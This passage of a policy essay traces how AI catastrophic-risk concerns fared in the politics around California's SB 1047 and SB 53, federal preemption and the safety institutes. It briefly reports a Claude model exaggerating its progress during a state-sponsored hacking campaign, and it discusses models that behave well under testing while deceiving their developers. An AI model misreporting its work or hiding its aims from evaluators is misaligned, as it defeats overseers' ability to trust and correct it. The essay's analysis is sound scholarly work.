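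OpenAI instead argued that national security risks such as biological weapons were a matter for the federal government. In doing so, it more or less accepted the danger and disputed who should handle it.

Both sides also fought over polls. After opponents published one with loaded wording, the two sides agreed on neutral wording for another, which found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. This is decent evidence that Californians supported the bill, but it doesn't show that they knew about it beforehand, because many respondents may have first heard of it from the pollster.

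Astral Codex Ten argued that the fight had also won over parts of the left, by showing that people worried about AI catastrophe would stand up to technology companies. One of its examples is Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, who had dismissed most claims about AI as hype. In an article supporting safety legislation, he told his readers about engineered viruses and massive cyberattacks. But Robinson said he had changed his mind after using ChatGPT, so the bill may have prompted the article without changing his view.

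### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

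Many of the bill's supporters did not believe these reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Newsom had worried weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on small developers and was now rejecting the bill because it did not cover them. He and Astral Codex Ten both suspected that lobbying had more to do with the veto. If they were right, the veto message is a poor guide to Newsom's motives, but it still shows that he thought he could publicly defend rejecting the bill while endorsing its premise.

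Newsom also wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation about threats", though he did not say whose conversation he meant. Wiener went further, claiming that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally and made the major companies get specific about the protections they could offer. Wiener had a motive to find something good in a defeat. Newsom had less of one, although a compliment is easy to include in a veto message.

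### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's next actions are better evidence. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li and two other academics, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help lead work on guardrails for AI. He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessments of potential catastrophic events, which would count as working attention if the agencies followed through. A California Legislature analysis quotes Wiener's office saying that the resulting expert group began "as part of" the veto. The group published its final report in June 2025.

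Wiener's February 2025 version of SB 53 mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and its lack of reporting and auditing duties disappointed some safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, after the expert group's report came out, he added provisions that Encode AI (2025) described as drawing on its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) likewise said the bill was meant to implement the report.

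Shared sponsors and provisions, along with stated motives, leave little doubt that SB 53 descends from SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. Much of the content carried over, including published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Economic Security California Action called it the end of a "multi-year campaign".

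The public fight's contribution is harder to judge. Wiener had proposed SB 294 before the fight and might well have kept pursuing legislation without it. The expert group most plausibly depended on the conflict, because a governor rarely convenes leading academics to show what he will do instead of signing a minor bill.

### New York and Illinois

The evidence of influence is much weaker outside California. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener added the main safety duties to SB 53. The act's original text therefore cannot have copied those duties, although The New Republic wrote in late 2025 that New York had already "replicated" SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, so it is reasonable to think the final version drew on SB 53. New York's legislators could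 have borrowed from SB 1047 for the earlier version, but a similar subject and a later date do not show that they did.

The only evidence that California or New York influenced Illinois's SB 315 is that it came later and broadly resembles their laws. The New Republic counted Illinois among the states considering legislation similar to SB 53, and Illinois later enacted a frontier AI law. Its legislators may have copied California or New York, but they could also have been responding to the same national advocates or to new models.

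These state laws clearly did influence Washington, since Obernolte and Trahan's draft set out to federalize all three.

### What the defeats of preemption achieved

The industry's attempts to stop state laws may also have strengthened the case for regulation. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued this in December 2025, after the attempt to preempt state laws through the defence bill failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and Senator Ted Cruz had twice pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard, and had united people as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon against them. The two attempts also took five months, during which AI became less popular.

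Transformer wrote that the industry's position was already shifting. Nathan Leamer runs a group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of the fight, he had endorsed a framework that, according to the article, would have looked too expansive six months earlier. The article predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in the next round.

That prediction has been fairly accurate in the House, where the main proposals of 2026 all included federal safety duties. But growing public dislike of AI could have produced much of this even without the earlier defeats.

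The case for regulation can also grow stronger without people learning more about pathogens or cyberattacks. The New Republic, for instance, discussed the fight over preemption alongside the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Readers who remember that case have learned about a serious harm, but it is not one of the three frontier risks.

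### How much of the argument was about the risks

People can argue loudly about a bill without learning much about the danger it is meant to address. Much of the case against SB 1047 was that it would slow innovation, hurt California's competitiveness and drive companies out of the state. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that universities would suffer most. Wiener limited key duties to models that a developer controls and set a $10 million threshold for modified versions. These changes answered some of the complaints but did not help people understand the risk from viruses.

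Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, observed that people often presented the bill as a choice between innovation and regulation. They urged future opponents to be explicit about how severe, likely and imminent they expected the harms to be. Their request suggests that the campaign had not forced everyone to be specific, contrary to Wiener's claim.

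But the dispute about open models was partly about risk. Bengio argued that such models could do irreversible harm and that terms of service forbidding illegal use would not prevent it. Someone who followed that exchange could have learned why a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after others have copied it.

Schattschneider's own theory also gives reason for doubt. He thought that conflicts compete for the public's attention, so that a great one "overwhelms a multitude of lesser ones", and that a bigger, unrelated conflict threatened a cause more than its direct opponents did. New participants also bring their own concerns, which the side that drew them in cannot choose. Members of Congress entered the SB 1047 fight wanting to talk about deepfakes and discrimination.

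The passage of SB 53 also does not show that legislators had become more worried. The veto of SB 1047 may have kept attention on the subject, but Wiener asked for much less the second time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and the bill left out SB 1047's compulsory audits and shutdown capability. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, compared with 29 to 9 for SB 1047 the year before, but it voted before the July amendments, when the bill was mostly about whistleblowers.

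### The missing before-and-after count

If the fight over SB 1047 made the risks better known, news stories and internet searches about, say, AI and biological weapons should have risen during 2024, most of all in California, and stayed higher after the veto. Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories, searches or hearings that tests this.

The most relevant data come from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026), which examines *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025 and finds that the subject became prominent and persistent over that period. But yearly figures from one business newspaper are too coarse to separate the effect of a Californian bill on coverage from the effect of everything else that happened in AI in 2024.

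*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) breaks news coverage down by type of risk. In its North American sample, 6.7% of articles dealt with existential risks, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for risks to legal rights. This suggests that the gravest risks received little of the coverage, but a single snapshot cannot show whether their share had grown.

Any such count would also need to start well before February 2024, because governments and companies had already begun to address these risks. Most major developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Wiener adapted his computing threshold from President Biden's executive order. The fight over SB 1047 therefore cannot explain why officials and companies noticed the dangers. It could more plausibly have informed the actors, students and magazine readers who joined later, but showing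 this would require knowing what they thought about AI before the campaign reached them.

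## The view that governments and companies pick the risks that suit them

Other critics think the intensity of the political conflict matters less than who chooses which risks it covers. In their view, officials and executives keep talking about the dangers that serve their purposes and drop the rest. A minister can warn about bioweapons and set aside biased software in the same speech, and overall official concern about AI may hardly change.

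People make this charge against very different targets. Some accuse governments of dropping all risks except those related to national security. Critics of the AI industry say companies talk about catastrophe to hide the harm they already do. Opponents of regulation say safety-minded companies, above all Anthropic, spread fear to get rules that favour them.

### From safety to security

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science ministry, DSIT, expected early tests to cover abilities that could help attackers, such as hacking and biology; effects on society,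 including discrimination; the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control.

The tone had changed by 11 February 2025, when the American vice-president said he had come to talk about opportunity and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He did warn of some dangers, including ideological bias in AI systems and authoritarian regimes that use stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda.

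Three days later Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

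The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name on 3 June, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The department said the institute's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The table compares what officials said each body would work on.

| Risk | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute after February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
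|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Manipulation of people | Included | Included | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a listed priority | Added | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not named |

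Bias is clearly the risk that lost out in Britain. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge scheme. Bias therefore still received some attention elsewhere in government. But the scheme supports new tools against discrimination, whereas the institute can examine a company's model before its public release.

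The institute continued to work on misalignment after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle told the committee's chair that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's next research agenda included systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, according to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*. Its alignment team wrote that no known technical protection is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people at most intellectual work. In June 2026 the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

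Britain had also begun narrowing its focus earlier. The organisers of the 2023 summit chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* pointed to other international bodies working on wider harms. On the day the institute was renamed in 2025, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The claim was convenient, but the summit's agenda partly supports it.

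The American change is harder to judge. The word "demonstrable", which Representative Lofgren had also used in arguing against SB 1047, favours dangers that a tester can already show in a laboratory. It is fairly easy to show that a model can write working attack code. But a model with aims of its own may behave well during tests, so this standard could give misalignment a lower priority even if nobody intended that. Lutnick promised to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. That task clearly covers a Chinese model with a hidden backdoor, but it may not cover an American model that deceives its own developer.

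MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's view has some support, because the institute had already set up a task force on national security testing in November 2024, under President Biden. But Carvao's does too, because *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

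### Why bias left, and why the G7 does not fit

National security only partly explains these choices, which also reflect party politics. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. Senator Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended deleting misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risks. Someone who removes those subjects because they are associated with the other party would presumably do so even if America had no foreign enemies.

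The security explanation fits the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, even less well. In 2023 its members wrote a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus found that their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". The main risks it discussed were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. If the leaders had kept the risks that suited their security services, they would have kept bioweapons. They dropped both bioweapons and deepfake fraud, so the statement looks more like a decision to talk about growth.

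Kraus attributes much of this retreat to the Trump administration, and suggests that allies may have wanted to avoid another quarrel with Washington. But France changed its position before Trump returned to office. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, and he warned that the act "could kill Mistral". The French government's new position followed Mistral's interest quite closely.

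### The case for choosing security

A testing institute with a hundred or so technical staff cannot study everything, so choosing among risks is not in itself a fault. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended the security focus on its merits in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He proposed asking whether AI lets people do something that used to be impossible, or possible only for a few well-funded groups. He included pathogen design, because only advanced state programmes could once do it, but excluded deepfakes, because people have always spread false images and existing law can mostly cope with better ones. He made an exception for privacy, because AI can infer that someone is pregnant or depressed from data that person shared for another reason.

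Frazier also argued that a security agenda would be easier to pass because both parties care about national security and narrow rules leave most businesses alone. He may well be right, but this makes it hard for an outsider to tell a reasoned choice from a convenient one. His test also assumes that existing laws work against old harms. A rejected job applicant can sue under discrimination law only if someone finds out how the software made the decision, and that may require the testing that Britain's institute gave up.

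AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the British change for a different reason. It took the institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier AI in defence and security work, where weaknesses in the models could endanger the country. Such a government has more reason to study what enemies might do with AI than to publicise what could go wrong with its own. On the day of the renaming, Britain also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

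### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

The argument that catastrophe is a distraction comes mostly from researchers who study discrimination, labour and surveillance. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written an influential critique of language models, responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training larger models. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* that August. Their combined argument has four steps.

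1. AI already hurts people. Gebru and her colleagues named exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Bender and Hanna added wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.
2. People cause these harms when they build and deploy systems. Stories about powerful digital minds make the machine look responsible and let its makers off.
3. Lawmakers and reporters have limited time, and imagined disasters take some of it away from actual victims.
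4. Companies benefit. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying, and rules about a distant disaster cost less today than rules about data or wages.

Some people make the argument without the fourth step. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji accusing safety advocates, rather than companies, of an ideological focus on speculative risks. Such a focus can distract others even if the advocates are sincere. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, quote the harsher version, in which technology companies use the fear of catastrophe as a "sleight-of-hand trick." They also concede that many people who fear catastrophe treat present harms as trivial by comparison, which gives the critics a real grievance.

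The first step is true. The second is a good criticism of some speeches, but it fits the laws that followed poorly because frontier safety laws put duties on the developer. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued a company for what its model did, so a company hoping to escape responsibility would have had little reason to want that bill.

Researchers have since run experiments to test the third step, the claim that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out attention to other harms. The state laws of 2024 already give some reason to doubt it. Very few of them dealt with catastrophic risks, despite more than a year of public warnings about extinction, so the warnings don't seem to have distracted state legislators much. Legislators might have passed stronger laws on discrimination without the warnings, but lobbying by business groups explains their failure to do so at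 least as well.

The fourth step is doubtful because companies said different things. Transformer reported that Nick Clegg of Meta wanted attention to go to "current problems", such as detecting AI-generated content, rather than "speculative future risks". The critics made almost word for word the same request, though Transformer doubted that Meta meant it. According to Arnold and Toner, another technology executive told lawmakers to wait for meaningful harm and ignore "imaginary scenarios". A manifesto popular with venture capitalists listed both existential risk and tech ethics as enemies.

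OpenAI fits the argument better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of extinction in 2023 while the company lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047. One could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was willing to raise alarm about AI in general but opposed any specific rule. But SB 1047 was itself aimed at catastrophic risks. If OpenAI's warnings were meant to steer lawmakers towards legislation harmless to the company, it should have welcomed the bill.

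According to both Transformer and Arnold and Toner, the quarrel itself was the distraction, because it divided the opposition to the industry's lobbyists. Arnold and Toner suggested measures such as outside audits, public tracking of incidents and clear liability, which each camp could support for its own reasons. The Great American AI Act later included audits and incident reports. By then many of the two camps' organisations were working together, though mainly against preemption.

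### Accusations of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In Paris, Vance asked his audience to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, because the rules might protect the company from competitors. A start-up with ten employees cannot afford the lawyers and auditors that a large company can.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay about his fear of AI systems that their makers do not fully understand. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

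Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said the company preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said Anthropic sells its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

The revenue threshold is a strong answer to the charge as Sacks made it, because a law whose main duties fall on a few very large companies is a poor way to crush small competitors. The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 also weakens his case, since one would expect incumbents to ask for safety rules that protected them.

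A weaker version of the charge still stands, which is that Anthropic could believe its warnings and also profit from them. It had published its own safety framework in 2023, so a law that made everyone publish one would require little extra work from it and might embarrass a less careful rival. Anthropic also sells itself as the responsible choice, and customers will value that more if they are worried about AI.

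*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. The experts worried chiefly that industry capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine information management. How often experts mentioned a channel is weak evidence of how well it works, and 17 people in one policy community may well share the same suspicions.

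The experts' forecasts in the interviews have been moderately accurate. The two failed attempts at preemption in 2025 aimed at the kind of outcome the experts feared, but the House proposals of 2026 included duties that much of the industry had resisted two years earlier.

Companies may have set the agenda in a less visible way, through the form of the rules. Developers helped shape the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, under which each would publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. SB 53 then required large developers to publish such frameworks, and the Great American AI Act would have done the same. When a law requires a document that companies invented, it is more likely to adopt the companies' ideas about which risks belong in it.

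### Which risks OpenAI chose to test

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature, sorted into 24 categories.

OpenAI prioritized testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues matched these to parts of three categories in the catalogue, so the other 21 of its 24 categories were not priorities for testing. OpenAI planned some research on three of those 21, including AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. The remaining 18 included discrimination, privacy, misinformation, fraud, and the loss of human agency. OpenAI had rated an earlier model's ability to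 persuade, but persuasion was no longer a testing priority.

The company explained its choice with five criteria. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. By "severe" it meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biased hiring software is unlikely to meet that definition, however widely it is used. Requiring risks to be measurable works against misalignment for much the same reason as the American government's word "demonstrable" does.

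Twenty-one out of 24 is less damning than it sounds, because the fraction depends on how the catalogue divides up risks. For example, it has three categories for discrimination and toxic content but only one for cyberattacks and all kinds of weapons. OpenAI also describes the framework as only one part of its safety work, so another team may be addressing a risk that the framework leaves out. The study is better evidence of which risks the company considered catastrophic than of which ones it ignored.

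More seriously, Coggins and colleagues pointed out that even for the three risks OpenAI did choose, the framework lets the chief executive, or someone he appoints, decide how much money the tests get and reject the safety group's advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, but a company can still put a release date ahead of a danger at the top of its published list.

### Where the accusations contradict each other

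These critics cannot all be right about which risks get too much attention. Sacks thought fear of powerful AI had taken over state politics. The researchers who call catastrophe a distraction would agree with him about that fear, but they want more rules for companies, while he wanted fewer. Critics of the security agenda complain that governments kept bioweapons and cyberattacks on the agenda but dropped bias, and that complaint has little to do with whether Anthropic gained.

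The security explanation best fits the two testing institutes, which kept cyber and biological misuse among their priorities but dropped bias. It fits less well elsewhere. The White House's March 2026 requests to Congress for a national AI law included child protection and electricity prices but none of the three frontier risks, although the White House returned to frontier testing that June. The same administration had chosen different risks for its scientists and its voters. Both choices may have suited it, but almost any choice can look self-serving afterwards. The claim of self-interest can be tested only if someone states beforehand what a government or company wants and which risks that would lead it to drop.

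Proving that a government or company has a motive to exaggerate or downplay a risk would not show how large the risk is. Anthropic gains if people take misuse seriously, and Meta gains if they don't, but neither interest affects how serious the danger is. In 2024, Anthropic forecast that serious misuse was perhaps one to three years away, so by 2027 people can check that forecast against what attackers have done with AI.

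## The view that events, not politics, decide what gets attention

Others think politicians mostly react to events. In their view, a risk gets attention when a new model can do something alarming or an incident makes the news, whatever the parties are fighting about at the time. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, so cyber misuse would have gotten the White House's attention even if nobody had proposed to override a state law.

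Two disclosures by Anthropic offer a rough test of this view. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign, and the Trump administration kept pushing for preemption. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Eight weeks later Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. If events alone set the agenda, the espionage campaign should have had a greater effect on policy.

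### When an event changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term *focusing event* for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. An industry that usually handles the subject quietly therefore gets no head start in explaining the event away.

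John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that an event is rarely enough by itself. Specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested, while elections and appointments change who is in power for unrelated reasons. Policy changes when somebody connects a pressing problem to a proposal that is ready and a politician who wants it. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The spill pushed members to act, and they drew on earlier proposals to pass the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

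AI incidents differ from oil spills because the company involved often decides when the public hears about them. Anthropic identified the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its report two months later. It also chose when to announce Mythos. Neither disclosure fits Birkland's definition neatly, and people who already suspected Anthropic of stoking fear could treat both as publicity.

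### The espionage campaign and the preemption order

In a letter to Dario Amodei, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) summarised Anthropic's report that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in several cases. The targets included technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies. According to the report, the group used Claude for 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in mainly for larger decisions, such as what data to steal. Claude also exaggerated its progress and invented some credentials.

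Anthropic published the report on 13 November. Five days later Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump bemoans ‘woke AI’ in urging ‘one federal standard’ for technology* (2025). He did mention China, but as a competitor, writing that without one standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that his staff had been pressing members of Congress for preemption for several weeks, so the campaign began before Anthropic's report and continued after it.

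When Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, Trump promised on 8 December to act himself (Roll Call, *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*, 2025). Three days later he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order that does not mention cyberattacks. His main example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he claimed might force models to produce false results.

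The espionage campaign got some attention in Congress. Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, asked the administration to answer questions about it by 9 January. The House committee invited Amodei to a hearing on 17 December, where the campaign was discussed in depth, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. But the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services. In its letter, the committee treated the campaign as Chinese misuse of an American product, credited Anthropic with detecting and disrupting the attack, and proposed no duties for developers.

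### What the White House did after Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and claimed it had found thousands of vulnerabilities. Global News reported that officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met senior bankers to discuss the threat, because banks depend on old software. On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, met Amodei, even though Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

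Fear was only part of the reason, as officials also wanted to use Mythos. A source close to the negotiations told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to deprive itself of the new model's advances.

In May the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, thought the administration was turning towards testing, "albeit inconsistently and ambiguously". For example, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and Wiles rebuked him on social media.

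By then officials had drafted an order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the reversal to calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who described the order as "just something doomers wanted".

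Trump also faced pressure to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the testing, and more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had asked for a rule that powerful models need government approval. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. Even allowing for the group's possible bias, Trump could not assume that his own voters opposed signing.

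On 2 June Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which is mostly about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal systems, help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. It also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme and a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The government gets 30 days of early access, a third of what the May draft allowed. One clause rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence, which Sacks had feared.

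Austin and Barsky (2026) called this a notable shift for an administration that had been nearly hands-off. But the order came with no new money, and much of the work fell to CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff to budget cuts. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that CISA was planning to hire a little over 300 people after losing about 1,000.

Ten days after Trump disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. In a letter of 12 June, it told the company to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic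 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the company understood the concern to be a way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable's use for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written explanation.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach the wrong users.

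Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this a remarkable shift, because before Mythos the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI for months and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. The orders support his account on cyber misuse, where Mythos led to a new policy, but the White House did not give up on preemption. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, an aide who had worked with Sacks to promote preemption in Congress, was carrying on Sacks's agenda in the White House. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

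### Why Mythos had more effect than an actual attack

Oddly, an attack with victims moved policy less than Mythos, a model that its developer had withheld. One explanation is that officials had more to do about Mythos. By the time Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it had banned the accounts and warned the targets, so Congress could do little except hold a hearing. Mythos was a sign that other people would soon have models that could find the same software flaws, so banks and agencies had to fix them first. Most of the June order deals with that work.

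The people in charge had also changed. Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. Bessent then led much of the response, and as Treasury secretary he had an obvious reason to worry about banks. In November, the proposal closest to presidential action had been preemption, and a draft of that order leaked a week after the espionage report. Kingdon's account fits both cases fairly well. A senior official wanted to act when Mythos was announced, and a testing centre already existed, but the White House was busy with preemption when the espionage report came out.

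Sacks's departure had nothing to do with Mythos, so the model does not fully explain the change. But Sacks still had enough influence to stop the signing in May, and the order came back twelve days later anyway. The pressure from Mythos apparently survived opposition, though in a weaker form.

OpenAI's treatment is evidence against the view that capabilities alone determine attention. Its GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Kahn. Yet the White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos and did not scrutinise OpenAI's wider release in the same way. Anthropic's announcement was earlier and more dramatic, and the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Any of these could explain the difference. The treatment was more even by the end of June, as OpenAI had also received a request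 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

The espionage campaign may also have made officials more willing to believe the next warning. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### September 2026

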